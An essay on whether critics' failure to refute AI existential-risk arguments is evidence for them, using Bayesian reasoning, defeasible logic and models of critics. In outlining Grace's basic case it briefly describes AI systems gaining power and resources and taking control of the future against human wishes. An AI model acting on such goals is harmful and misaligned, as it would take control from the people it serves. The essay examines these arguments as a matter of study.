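# Absence of refutation as evidence for an AI risk argument

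## What does it mean to say that an AI risk argument is unrefuted?

An AI risk argument is a chain of premises meant to show that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is likely enough to cause a catastrophe that action is warranted. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave one of the best-known versions in *Superintelligence* (2014). In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) find two routes to disaster in this literature. The first is that people may misuse AI, for example to build a biological weapon, or have accidents with it. The second is that AI systems may come to pursue goals that conflict with human survival.

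Arguments about clashing goals mostly concern systems more capable than any human, so experiments on today's systems can settle only some of the arguments' claims. People have therefore debated them largely by argument and reply, and some treat the state of the debate as evidence in its own right. Stuart Armstrong, in *The failure of counter-arguments argument*, holds that the repeated failure of criticism should raise confidence in AI risk by more than the argument alone does. Whether he is right depends first on what "unrefuted" means, and people use the word for several different situations.

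### The basic case

A reader complained beneath Armstrong's post that he never says which argument "the AI risk argument" is. The complaint is fair, since nobody can look for a flaw in an argument without knowing its premises. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, wrote out what she takes the usual premises to be and then attacked them. She posted the piece on the website of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. By "superhuman" she means somewhat more capable than the most capable human. In outline:

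1. If people build superhuman AI systems, any given system is likely to be goal-directed.
2. If people build goal-directed superhuman systems, the outcomes those systems aim at will probably be about as bad, by human lights, as an empty universe.
3. If most goal-directed superhuman systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad.

Grace supports the first premise by noting that goal-directed systems are useful and so worth money, that training may produce them unintentionally, and that a system with somewhat inconsistent aims may have reason to make itself more consistent. The reasons for the second are that nobody knows how to give a machine human goals, that most other goals give a system some reason to control everything, and that training may leave a system with goals other than the ones its makers wanted. A harmful goal can also be useful for a time. For example, a system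 that only maximises a company's revenue may serve the company well until it has enough influence to do damage. The third premise rests on the idea that superhuman systems would either destroy humanity quickly or slowly gather power and resources until they controlled the future.

The hedges ("likely", "probably", "very likely") affect what counts as a flaw in the argument. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the three steps has a probability of 0.8 given the steps before it. The probability of a bad future is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. If a critic shows that the first step deserves only 0.3, the result drops to about 0.19. The critic has then found a flaw in an argument that catastrophe is more likely than not, but not in an argument that the risk is one in ten.

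Here, an argument is sound when its premises are true and support the conclusion as strongly as its proponent claims. A flaw is a false premise or bad inference serious enough to break that support, and a refutation is a public demonstration of a flaw that competent readers accept after hearing the reply. A modest claim is harder to refute because it asserts less. Grace, for example, ends by calling existential risk from AI a reasonable concern and says she does not see how anyone would come to think it overwhelmingly likely. A later page on her group's wiki, AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents*, concludes that a closely related argument is "suggestive but not watertight". Showing that such an argument is not watertight does not refute anyone who has already said so.

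### A flawed argument can have a true conclusion

Someone can predict rain from a horoscope and get wet all the same. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put the point in a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument about it is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | ¬A) P(¬A).

The overall chance of a catastrophe is the sum of two terms. The first covers the case in which the argument holds, and the second covers the case in which it fails and the catastrophe may happen anyway. The second term matters especially for reports that call a disaster extremely unlikely. Suppose a report puts the chance at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster if it is. The overall chance is then just over one in a million, and nearly all of it comes from the second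 term.

The formula also applies to an argument for danger. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that a reader thinks the basic case is 50% likely to be sound. She thinks a bad future is 80% likely if it is sound and 10% likely if it is not, because AI might bring disaster by some other route. Her overall probability of a bad future is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.45. A refutation would lower it only to 0.10. If the critics' failure persuades her to raise P(A) from 0.5 to 0.6, her probability of a bad future rises from 0.45 to 0.52. As long as the two conditional probabilities stay fixed, the change in her probability of a bad future equals the change in P(A) multiplied by the difference between those two probabilities, here 0.7. So a reader who thinks a bad future is almost as likely if the argument is unsound as if it is sound has little reason to care whether anyone has refuted it.

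Ord and colleagues also give a real case in which an argument failed but its conclusion held up. Physicists had defended the safety of a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory partly on the grounds that cosmic rays constantly cause similar collisions without having destroyed the Earth, the Moon or the stars. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be around to observe its destruction. By then the collider had run for five years on the basis of the flawed report. When Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the error, they put the risk below one in a trillion per year, lower than the bound in the original analysis.

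### Objections to the conclusion, to the support, and to neither

The basic case is meant to show that its conclusion is likely, not to prove it, so it is what philosophers call defeasible reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* defines reasoning as defeasible when it is rationally compelling but not deductively valid, so new information can overturn the conclusion even if the premises are still true. The philosopher John Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning* distinguishes two ways this can happen. A rebutting defeater is a reason to deny the conclusion, while an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the premises support it, which leaves open whether the conclusion is true.

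In his example, someone sees many white swans and infers that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, says that not all swans are white, which rebuts the inference. Then Simon, who is reliable, says that Herbert is incompetent. This undercuts Herbert's claim by removing the reason to believe it. It gives no reason to think that all swans are white, since an incompetent ornithologist may be right by accident.

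Much of Grace's criticism is undercutting. The basic case expects goal-directed machines because businesses will pay for systems that get results. But Grace argues that a machine could keep a house tidy using a huge stock of if-then reflexes, without ever looking for new ways to do it or gathering resources for the purpose. Commercial pressure may favour that mild sort of goal-directedness, while the second premise requires the zealous sort. If she is right, the premises don't support any conclusion about whether the future will be good. Another of her remarks is a rebuttal. She says that rapid destruction of the world looks unlikely from the start because no entity has ever done it. This is a reason to doubt the outcome, but it doesn't identify a fault in any particular step. Someone who has strong reasons of this kind may conclude that a premise must be false without being able to say which.

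Some well-known objections don't challenge the basic case for AI risk. One is the distraction argument, which holds that talk of existential risk draws attention and resources away from harms that AI causes now. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct it from newspapers, blogs and a *Nature* editorial. Its premises are that such talk feeds hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussion, and turns companies' and legislators' attention to the future. They find these premises poorly supported. For instance, they see no evidence that the talk caused the investment, which the success of ChatGPT explains more simply. But even if every premise were true, all three steps of the basic case could still be true. The distraction argument is about what people should discuss, so its failure is not evidence for the basic case, and it doesn't belong in a count of failed critiques.

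Refuting even a relevant objection may strengthen an argument less than it seems to. On Pollock's account, once Simon has answered Herbert's objection, the original inference about swans is reinstated with the same strength it had before. Any added strength has to come from what the episode reveals about the search for flaws, which depends on what kind of search it was.

### Four situations that go by one name

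"Nobody has refuted it" may be true of an argument in any of these states:

1. Unexamined: nobody competent has looked for a flaw.
2. Silently examined: people have looked and published nothing.
3. Contested: critics have published objections, and readers have judged that the objections fail.
4. Repaired: an objection succeeded, and proponents changed the argument to escape it.

If nobody has published a response to an AI risk argument, readers may have checked it carefully, dismissed it, or never examined it. Readers who check every step and find no error rarely have anything to publish, and those who find an error on the first page may lose interest and not write it up.

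Whether an argument is contested or unexamined can also depend on where one looks. Swoboda and colleagues report that critics of existential risk have been loud in interviews, opinion pieces and social media, but that hardly any scholarly publications develop the critical position rigorously. So in early 2025, critics were contesting the same arguments in the press that they had barely examined in journals. The state can also vary by premise, if critics all attack the claim about machine goals and none address the claim about taking control.

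A repaired argument is strictly a new argument. Critics' checking of the old version still applies to the premises that were kept, but not to the new ones. Armstrong counts continual patching as a sign of a flaw, so he needs to distinguish a repaired argument from a contested one, and in practice people disagree about which kind they are looking at.

### Who decides that an objection failed

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) reduce the standard argument to two premises. The first is that AI may reach superintelligence, at which point humans lose control. The second, which Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis, is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They claim that the two premises use "intelligence" in different senses. Losing control requires general intelligence, which covers every human ability, including reasoning about ethics.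 The orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, which is skill in achieving whatever goal one already has. If they are right, the premises cannot be combined and the argument is invalid.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He argues that a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips may be able to reflect on that goal, but needs a standard for comparing it with another. Its standard is the number of paperclips, so it will nearly always keep the goal. He grants that some issues remain unsettled if there are objective moral truths, but still calls the argument "very much alive and kicking".

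Müller and Cannon also discussed their paper on LessWrong, an online forum where many proponents write, in a post titled *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*. They said that an invalid argument for AI risk does not show that AI is safe. One commenter objected that most proponents believe only that superintelligent AI could escape control, not that it definitely would. Müller and Cannon had meant "definitely", but they conceded that the argument may not need so strong a claim and may have "a different shape".

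So people can judge the same objection in three ways. Those who raised it think it shows that the standard argument is invalid. Häggström thinks it failed, which makes the argument contested. Someone persuaded by the commenter's correction could say that the argument was repaired, or that critics had misstated it from the start. The reply to Grace is similarly ambiguous. *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* (Jenner and Treutlein, 2022) argues that her objections either have answers in existing work or disappear under a slightly different version of the argument.

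Häggström cites his own earlier writings among the works that advance the argument, so his verdict is a proponent's. His reasoning may still be good, and readers can check it. When commenters pressed Armstrong on how he knew that the critics had failed, he said that it was a judgement call. One of them pointed out that a convinced creationist also finds every criticism of creationism unconvincing. An outsider can learn something from a verdict of "failed" only if the judge would have said "succeeded" had the objection been good.

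### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which an observation should change a belief. Its simplest form uses odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the observation = odds before × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an observation is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 20% chance that her neighbours are on holiday, which is odds of 1 to 4. She then sees that their car is gone. The chance of that is 90% if they are on holiday and 30% if they are not, since they might be at work. The likelihood ratio is 90/30 = 3, so the odds become 3 to 4, or about 43%. She also sees that their front door is shut. It would be shut in either case, so the ratio is 1 and her estimate should not change.

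The lack of a known refutation supports an AI risk argument only to the extent that it is more likely if the argument is sound than if it is flawed. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the first probability by the second. If nobody has examined the argument, the ratio is exactly 1, because no refutation would be known even if the argument were flawed. A record of failed objections is hardly stronger evidence if the person judging them would have rejected them all regardless of merit.

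### Premises that experiment cannot yet reach

How much a likelihood ratio matters depends on what other evidence there is. Suppose a claim starts at even odds and the critics' record has a likelihood ratio of 2. If a good experiment has already supplied a ratio of 100, the record moves the claim only from about 99.0% to 99.5%, so readers can ignore it. With no experiment, the same record moves the claim from 50% to 67%. Armstrong is describing this second situation when he says that people can use science to test creationism and history to judge Marx, but can use neither for AI risk. Ord and colleagues recommend testable predictions as a way to expose flawed arguments. If a risk estimate also implies a rate for smaller, more common accidents, people can check it by counting those accidents. If a premise makes no such prediction, readers have to rely on their own and other people's inspection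 of it.

Some parts of the basic case are easier to test in advance than others. Grace calls several of the gaps she finds in it empirical questions, including how quickly inconsistent systems become consistent and how much new thinking AI adds to the world's total. For each gap, she describes what the world might look like if the gap matters. If the gap about goal-directedness is real, for example, companies will have no trouble making systems that are not agents, and training will never produce an agent unexpectedly. Developers can watch for this as they build. It is much harder to observe in advance whether superhuman systems could take control from a humanity that resisted, because a full test would mean letting the disaster happen.

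The lack of experiments also makes the record harder to interpret. Anyone can check a critic's claim that an argument contains an arithmetic error, but no one can yet show whether Grace is right to suggest that the market will prefer mildly goal-directed machines. She herself says that a gap "is not necessarily unfillable" and that she might even expect someone to fill it. An objection like this has neither succeeded nor failed, so a count of refutations leaves it out.

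## Why would a failure to refute be evidence at all?

Stuart Armstrong wrote *The failure of counter-arguments argument*, posted on LessWrong in July 2013, for people who find an argument convincing but know they may have missed a subtle flaw or been swayed by good rhetoric. He advises them to look at how the critics have fared. Opposing experts presumably know the subject and want to expose the argument's weak points. If they keep attacking it and failing, a reader with no time to become an expert has good reason to trust it more. Their failure is stronger evidence than her own failure to find a flaw because, as Armstrong says, it means that many knowledgeable people have thought hard about the argument and haven't found one either.

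Armstrong thought that critics of AI risk had a poor record. His example was Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who had criticised the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk. Armstrong and MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky each wrote a reply that mostly repeated older points with a new emphasis, and Armstrong compared answering such critiques to painting by numbers. The example is weaker than he suggests. By his own description, Karnofsky was questioning the value of MIRI's focus on AI risk, and a charity can be a poor use of money even if the danger it works on is real. Easy replies are also ambiguous evidence, since an argument may be easy to defend because it is right or because it is so loose that a defender can always restate it.

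Armstrong also estimated that 30% of the strength of the AI risk argument comes from the argument itself and 70% from the failure of counter-arguments. He would have made the second share larger, but the most prominent AI researchers had not yet taken "a really good swing at it". He doesn't say how he measures strength, and he gives no calculation to support the split. One possible measure is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, since the likelihood ratios of independent pieces of evidence multiply and their logarithms add. Suppose that the argument and the failure of counter-arguments together multiply a reader's odds by 10. The argument then contributes a factor of 10^0.3, or about 2, and the failure of counter-arguments contributes a factor of 10^0.7, or about 5. A reader who began at odds of 1 to 10 would move to about 1 to 5 after reading the argument, and to even odds after learning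 that the counter-arguments had failed.

### Conservation of expected evidence

He does give a reason for the direction of the change. If successful critiques would have lowered someone's belief in AI risk, he says, their failure must raise it. He takes this from a principle that Yudkowsky (2007), in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, derives from probability theory. Before looking at some evidence, a person can list the beliefs she might hold afterwards and how likely she is to end up with each. The average of those beliefs, weighted by their likelihood, must equal the belief she has now:

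P(H) = P(H | E) P(E) + P(H | ¬E) P(¬E).

Yudkowsky illustrates it with Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and in 1631 described how their accusers reasoned. Accusers took an evil life as proof of a woman's guilt, but they also took a good life as proof, because witches try to look virtuous. They counted both fear and calm in prison as proof too. An accuser who knows he will become surer of her guilt whatever he sees has no reason to wait for the evidence, and he learns nothing from it when he sees it.

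Suppose a reader thinks an AI risk argument is 60% likely to be sound, and a capable critic is about to publish. If the argument has a flaw, the critic has a 50% chance of demonstrating it. If the argument is sound, the critic will fail. The critic's chance of success is then 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, and success would reduce the reader's belief to zero. Failure has a probability of 0.8 and would raise her belief to 0.6/0.8, or 75%. The average of these two beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, her original belief. If the critic had only a 5% chance of demonstrating a real flaw, failure would raise her belief to just 61%.

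So Armstrong is right about the direction, provided the critic had some chance of finding a real flaw. The principle doesn't support his 70%, because it doesn't determine how large the change should be. Abram Demski (2019) separates direction from size in *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence*. Someone who believes a universal law should expect to become slightly more confident each time a counterexample fails to appear, since a small chance of a very large drop balances those many small gains. Demski also points out that the opposite of observing something is failing to observe it, for whatever reason. A reader may not have heard of a refutation because nobody looked for a flaw, or because somebody published a refutation where she didn't see it.

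### Readers who always side with the argument

Armstrong's rule depends on judging that the critics failed. As one commenter pointed out, a convinced creationist would also judge that critics of creationism had failed. Armstrong replied that creationists have well-established failures of reasoning, and that he wanted a method for rational people. The commenter answered that people who want to be rational also hold some beliefs too strongly to judge criticism of them fairly, and that the method is least reliable for those beliefs. Armstrong agreed that this was a problem.

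Another commenter raised the "backfire effect", the finding that a correction can make people believe a false claim more firmly. Others doubted that the effect was real, and one noted that even the original paper had found it only among a few zealots. Later evidence supports their doubts. *backfire effect*, a collection of research excerpts on Gwern.net, includes a replication of a flu vaccine study, and the replication found no such effect. But the objection to Armstrong depends only on readers rejecting a good critique about as often as a bad one, so it can hold even if criticism doesn't backfire.

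Conservation of expected evidence limits how much confidence such readers can gain. After an observation, a person's confidence in a claim can be at most their earlier confidence divided by the probability they had given to that observation. Suppose a proponent is 60% confident in an argument and, before opening a new critique, is 99% sure that she will judge it a failure. If she does, her confidence can rise to at most 0.6/0.99, or 60.6%. This limit holds whether she was so sure because the argument is good or because she is stubborn. It also applies to Armstrong's painting by numbers. If he can predict that he will be able to answer the next critique, answering it should hardly raise his confidence.

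He suggested getting a less partisan verdict by leading an unconvinced person through the argument, a rebuttal and a counter-rebuttal, and asking only whether each rebuttal worked. That person could still be biased, but would not start out committed to the AI risk argument.

### Bad critiques

One commenter objected that he could have a computer generate millions of incoherent critiques of creationism, and their failure wouldn't make creationism any more likely. In his view, what counts is how much coherent thought the failed critiques contain, and how little of it they repeat. (He and Armstrong went on to disagree about what it shows when many experts make the same mistake.)

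Random text from a computer would fail to refute a flawed argument as surely as a sound one, so its failure has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence either way. But bad critiques can be evidence in other cases. The blogger Guive argues in *Updating on Bad Arguments* (2024) that if you thought you might well hear a good argument for a view and you hear a bad one, this is some evidence against the view. A critic with the skill and motive to find a flaw is less likely to publish a weak critique if there is a flaw to find, so a weak critique from such a person is some evidence that the argument is sound. Demski gives a similar rule for when a speaker selects evidence to win a debate. Listeners should estimate how convincing a case the speaker could have made anyway, and respond only to the difference. By this rule, a slick opinion piece against AI risk is weak evidence, since a skilled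 writer could produce one whether or not the argument was sound.

The post *bad arguments as evidence* gives a reason for caution. Suppose that people often saw God but knew they would be ridiculed for saying so. They might instead ask how eyes evolved, and others would hear a bad argument from people who had good evidence. Similarly, an engineer's years of experience might lead her to doubt that machines will become goal-directed. If she can't put that experience into words, she might defend her doubt with a poor analogy. The analogy's failure would be weak evidence against her view, because she didn't base her view on it.

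### Checking the argument oneself

Some commenters thought Armstrong was recommending the wrong method. One gave the example of Svante Arrhenius, the chemist who predicted that greenhouse gases would warm the planet. A reader can check his paper for mathematical mistakes and compare his assumptions with outside sources on how carbon dioxide absorbs light, how much of it people emit and what the atmosphere contains. The commenter thought that checking an argument directly is better than seeing whether critics manage to refute it, partly because people can fake the signs that an argument has withstood criticism.

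Armstrong replied that predictions about AI are hard to evaluate directly. He also told the commenter that "your own brainpower is overrated". He said a large group of experts is more likely than one reader to find a flaw, unless politics has corrupted the field. He agreed about outside sources and thought experts consult them too rarely. The commenter suspected that predictions about AI are easier to check than predictions about the climate.

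Armstrong has a point about numbers, but relying on the critics' record still depends on someone checking the argument directly. The record exists only because people did that checking, and if every reader relied on it, nobody would add to it. A reader who wants to know whether a critique failed also has to follow both the critique and the reply, and by then she has done much of the checking that Armstrong hoped to spare her.

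### "Nobody has disproved it"

Since John Locke, philosophers have classed "nobody has disproved it, so it is true" as a fallacy, the argument from ignorance. *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* (Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir, 2005) compares the standard example, that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't, with the argument that a drug is safe because nobody has found any side effects. Both arguments rely on a lack of contrary evidence, yet people reject the first and routinely accept the second.

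One way to separate them is to add a premise. Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, credits the philosopher Douglas Walton with noticing that some arguments from ignorance have a valid form. For an AI risk argument it would go like this:

1. Nobody has demonstrated a flaw in the argument.
2. If the argument had a flaw, somebody would have demonstrated it.
3. So the argument has no flaw.

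The conclusion follows, but the second premise is much too strong. Competent people sometimes miss flaws, so we can say at most that somebody would probably have demonstrated a flaw if the argument had one.

Bayesian probability can handle the "probably". In *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* (2004), Oaksford and Hahn argue that the textbook cases are weak rather than unsound. In *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength* (2006), Hahn and Oaksford attribute the weakness of the ghost argument to its content rather than its logical form. Ghosts seem unlikely to begin with, and nobody has a test that would reliably detect their presence or absence.

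Their method treats a search that finds nothing as a negative test result. Two numbers describe a test. Its sensitivity is the chance of a positive result when the thing is there, and its false positive rate is the chance of a positive result when it isn't. If the search is for a flaw in an argument, a positive result is a refutation. The sensitivity is the chance that the search produces a refutation if there is a flaw, and a false positive is a refutation that competent readers accept although the argument is sound. The likelihood ratio in favour of soundness when no refutation appears is then

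(1 − false positive rate) / (1 − sensitivity).

Suppose the false positive rate is 5% and the argument starts with a 50% chance of being sound. With a sensitivity of 40%, the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.6, or about 1.6, and the probability that the argument is sound rises to 61%. With a sensitivity of 90%, which a good drug trial might have for a common side effect, the ratio is 9.5 and the probability rises to 90%. If the sensitivity is only 5%, the ratio is 1 and the search provides no evidence.

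A refutation would have changed the reader's estimate more than the failed search did. With a sensitivity of 40% and a false-positive rate of 5%, a refutation is eight times as likely if the argument is flawed as if it is sound, and it would cut the probability that the argument is sound from 50% to 11%. Hahn and colleagues show that, from even odds, a positive result is stronger evidence than a negative one whenever false positives are rarer than misses, as long as the test is better than chance. They say that many clinical and psychological tests meet these conditions. If searches for flaws do too, one accepted refutation should outweigh one failed search.

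Some philosophers object instead that the ghost argument shifts the burden of proof, because someone who makes a claim owes others a reason for it. Hahn and colleagues answer that this only labels the problem. Missing evidence can be a good reason, so critics must explain why it is a bad one in this case before saying the speaker has shifted the burden. A proponent who says "show me the flaw" may therefore be offering evidence or dodging a request for it, depending on how likely people were to have found a flaw by then.

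### Has everyone replied?

In Hahn and colleagues' example, an employee asks the organiser of a staff picnic whether Smith is coming, and the organiser says that Smith hasn't said he isn't. This is no reason to expect him if nobody has replied to the invitation yet, but if everybody has replied, Smith must have accepted. In between, confidence should rise with the number of replies. Hahn and colleagues call a body of information epistemically closed to the degree that it would contain a fact if the fact were true, so the organiser's inbox becomes more closed as replies arrive. A railway timetable is almost completely closed, so a passenger who doesn't see Hatfield on the list of stops can conclude that the train doesn't stop there.

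The arithmetic is the same as for a test with no false positives. Suppose Smith was equally likely to come or not, and half of those who aren't coming have said so by now. If Smith has said nothing, the chance that he is coming is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5), or 67%.

Closure depends on somebody having looked or replied. In Stephens's example, a man who never looks at the snow outside his cabin won't see bear tracks whether or not a bear has visited, so he learns nothing from seeing none. The same is true if he looks but is staying with a friend who likes to cover tracks up. The phrase "no evidence" often leaves unclear whether anyone looked. *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication* gives the example of the World Health Organization's April 2020 statement that there was no evidence that people who had recovered from COVID-19 were protected from a second infection. Readers could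 take this to mean that scientists had looked for immunity and found none, or that they hadn't looked yet.

A commenter asked Armstrong whether he was assuming that effective criticisms, if they existed, would appear where readers could expect to find them. He said he was, and that he thought the assumption reasonable. The commenter pointed out that anyone who controls a debate can let in only bad criticisms, so good ones could exist without readers seeing them. Another commenter said that the arguments were hard to access, since understanding one of them meant reading about half of the Sequences, Yudkowsky's very long series of essays. Good critiques might be missing because few potential critics had seen a good statement of the case. Armstrong called this a good point and said that better counter-arguments might yet develop. But if the lack of good critiques in 2013 came partly from a lack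 of informed readers, it was weaker evidence than his 70% implies.

### How people judge missing evidence

Hahn and colleagues also tested whether people respond to the factors that matter in the Bayesian account. In their first experiment, 73 students and staff at Cardiff University read short dialogues on four topics, such as the privatisation of public transport. In each dialogue, one character tried to make another surer of a claim, and participants rated from 0 to 10 how convinced the listener should now be. Ratings averaged 5.58 when the argument came from a reliable source, such as a research body, and 3.21 when it came from an unreliable one, such as passers-by interviewed on television. The other differences were much smaller. Ratings averaged 4.53 for positive claims and 4.27 for negative ones, and 4.47 when the listener was already "fairly convinced" of the claim and 4.32 when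 he only "sort of believed" it.

The second experiment is closer to the case of an unrefuted argument because it included the pattern of the ghost example, where the lack of a denial is supposed to support a positive claim. In it, 72 undergraduates rated arguments based on a library catalogue, hospital notes, a newspaper archive and a train timetable. Arguments that relied on missing evidence always scored lower than those that relied on a positive statement. Those with the ghost pattern averaged 3.36, significantly above zero, but this is a weak test because ratings couldn't go below zero. The library result is more informative. Participants gave an average of 6.16 to the inference that a book is on the shelf because the catalogue doesn't say it isn't, but only 4.0 to the inference that it isn't on the shelf because the catalogue doesn't say it is. So people find some arguments with the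 ghost pattern fairly convincing, and their ratings depend on the source of the information.

These experiments show how people judge such arguments, which may differ from how they should judge them. The researchers use the ratings partly to check that their own intuitions are widely shared, but the case for Bayes' rule as a standard comes from probability theory. If the participants had ignored the source's reliability, they would have been making a mistake, and Bayes' rule would still have been the standard.

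### Missing proofs

Failing to find an argument for a claim can be evidence too, just as failing to find a refutation can. Eva and Hartmann (2017), in *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against*, prove that, under certain conditions, someone who fails to find a good argument for a claim should believe it less. They adapt an earlier theorem about scientists who fail to find a rival to their theory. Their proof assumes that the person is unsure how many good arguments for the claim exist. It also assumes that the more there are, the more likely the claim is to be true and the more likely she is to have found one. Finally, it assumes that once she knows how many there are, whether she has found one makes no further difference to how likely the claim is.

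Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a good argument exists for the claim that advanced AI will be safe. She puts the chance that AI will be safe at 80% if the argument exists and 30% if it doesn't, which gives 55% overall. If the argument exists, she had a 40% chance of finding it by now. She has looked and found nothing, so the probability that it exists falls from 50% to 37.5%, and the probability that AI will be safe falls from 55% to about 49%. A commenter on Armstrong's post reasoned similarly. He said that a convincing case for safety would have to describe a highly probable future in which people and machines develop in harmony indefinitely, and that this seemed very hard to do.

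Eva and Hartmann themselves object that the same reasoning works for the opposite claim. A skeptic can say that she has looked for a good argument that AI will be catastrophic and hasn't found one. If her numbers mirror those of the first reader, the two shifts cancel. Eva and Hartmann accept that this greatly restricts the use of such arguments. They say that a person who counts only one side's missing arguments is usually guilty of "selective epistemic vision", though they allow exceptions. The philosopher N. R. Hanson held that a disproof of green goblins consists only of the lack of any reason to believe in them, so nobody needs a separate argument against them. If he is right, only missing arguments for goblins count as evidence. This exception is hard to claim for AI, because proponents and skeptics have both offered substantive arguments, and each side can describe the other's view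 as the one that needs proof.

The failure of capable critics to refute a premise is evidence for it, so the failure of capable people to support it must be evidence against it. Grace, for instance, thought that somebody might yet fill the gaps she found in the basic case for AI risk. If capable people try for years to fill one and fail, that is evidence against the premise with the gap.

A commenter objected to Armstrong that if experts' failure to refute an argument is evidence for it, then their remaining unconvinced is evidence against it. Armstrong agreed, again citing conservation of expected evidence, but called it a small worry. He said there were many reasons to suspect that experts were not being rational about AI risk, and he could think of only one, the economist Robin Hanson, who had really grappled with the arguments and still rejected them. But if most experts have neither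 grappled with the arguments nor thought about them rationally, they are also unlikely to have found a flaw. Armstrong could answer that people who dislike a conclusion may be hard to persuade but still good at spotting mistakes in the case for it. Their failure to refute the argument would then still be some evidence for it, but only if they had studied it closely, and by his own count very few had.

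## How much should an unrefuted argument gain?

The gain depends on how likely critics were to refute the argument if it was flawed. Let D be the detection probability of the whole search, meaning the chance that somebody finds a flaw and demonstrates it publicly, if there is one. Let r be the chance that readers wrongly judge a sound argument refuted. A sound argument stays unrefuted with probability 1 − r and a flawed one with probability 1 − D, so the likelihood ratio in favour of soundness is

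(1 − r) / (1 − D).

This is the formula for a negative test result, with the critics and their audience together acting as the test.

The audience affects both r and D, and an argument gains more by surviving among people who are too eager to reject it than among people who almost never would. Suppose the argument's supporters do the judging. They never accept a bad objection, so r is 0, but they also reject most good ones, so D is only 0.2. The ratio is then 1/0.8, or 1.25. A hostile audience might accept a bad objection to a sound argument 30% of the time and a good objection to a flawed one 80% of the time, which makes the ratio 0.7/0.2, or 3.5.

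### Independent critics

Suppose each of n critics has the same probability d of demonstrating a flaw if there is one. If the critics are independent, the chance that all of them miss it is

1 − D = (1 − d)^n.

Suppose a reader thinks an AI risk argument is 40% likely to be sound. Each critic has a 20% chance of demonstrating a flaw if there is one, and nobody ever wrongly judges a sound argument refuted, so r is 0. The probability that five critics would all miss a real flaw is 0.8^5, or about 0.33. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 3, and their failure to refute the argument raises her probability that it is sound to 0.67. With twenty critics, the probability that all would miss a flaw falls to about 0.012, and their failure raises her probability to 0.98.

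On this model, failed refutations add up to strong evidence even when each critic is poor, provided there are enough of them. If each critic had only a 2% chance of demonstrating a flaw, a hundred failures would still raise her credence in the argument from 0.40 to 0.83. That should make a reader suspicious of the model. Its weak point is the assumption of independence, which means that if the argument is flawed, one critic's failure to see the flaw has no bearing on whether the next critic will see it.

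### Critics who miss the same flaws

Critics of AI risk arguments may have similar training, read the same summaries and begin with the same doubts. Suppose that 30% of the flaws the argument might have are invisible to every critic in the pool. Each critic still detects 20% of flaws overall, so each must detect 0.2/0.7, or about 29%, of the visible ones. The chance that all n critics miss a flaw is now

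1 − D = 0.3 + 0.7 × (1 − 0.2/0.7)^n.

The reader who began at 0.40 should end up at these probabilities:

| Critics who failed | Independent critics | 30% of flaws invisible to all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 0.98 | 0.69 |
| 100 | more than 0.99 | 0.69 |

A single critic's failure counts equally in both columns, so testing critics one at a time wouldn't reveal the difference, which appears only as failures accumulate. However many critics join the pool, the likelihood ratio can't exceed 1/0.3, or about 3.3, and twenty failures bring it close to that limit. Eighty more failures by the same kind of critic would add about a tenth of a percentage point to the reader's confidence in the argument. The failure of one outsider who could see 20% of the invisible flaws, and none of the others, would add more than four points. A proponent who wants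 a better record should therefore look for a new kind of critic.

Critics are more likely to miss a flaw in an argument's theory than one in its calculations. Ord and colleagues divide a scientific argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. To estimate the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth, for example, someone might use Newtonian mechanics as the theory, model a few bodies by their positions, speeds and masses, and then calculate the result. The probability that the whole argument holds is the probability that the theory is adequate, times the probability that the model is adequate given the theory, times the probability that the calculations are correct. Any careful outsider can check the calculations, but critics may share the theory and never think to question it. In an AI risk argument, the shared theory might be that intelligence is the pursuit of goals. A critic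 who accepts that view may spend years disputing the probabilities without discovering that the view is wrong.

Critics can also miss flaws because they all attack the same premise. Suppose an argument has three independent premises, each about 74% likely to be true, which makes it about 40% likely to be sound. If critics search the first premise thoroughly enough to rule out any flaw, the argument is still only 0.74 × 0.74, or about 55%, likely to be sound.

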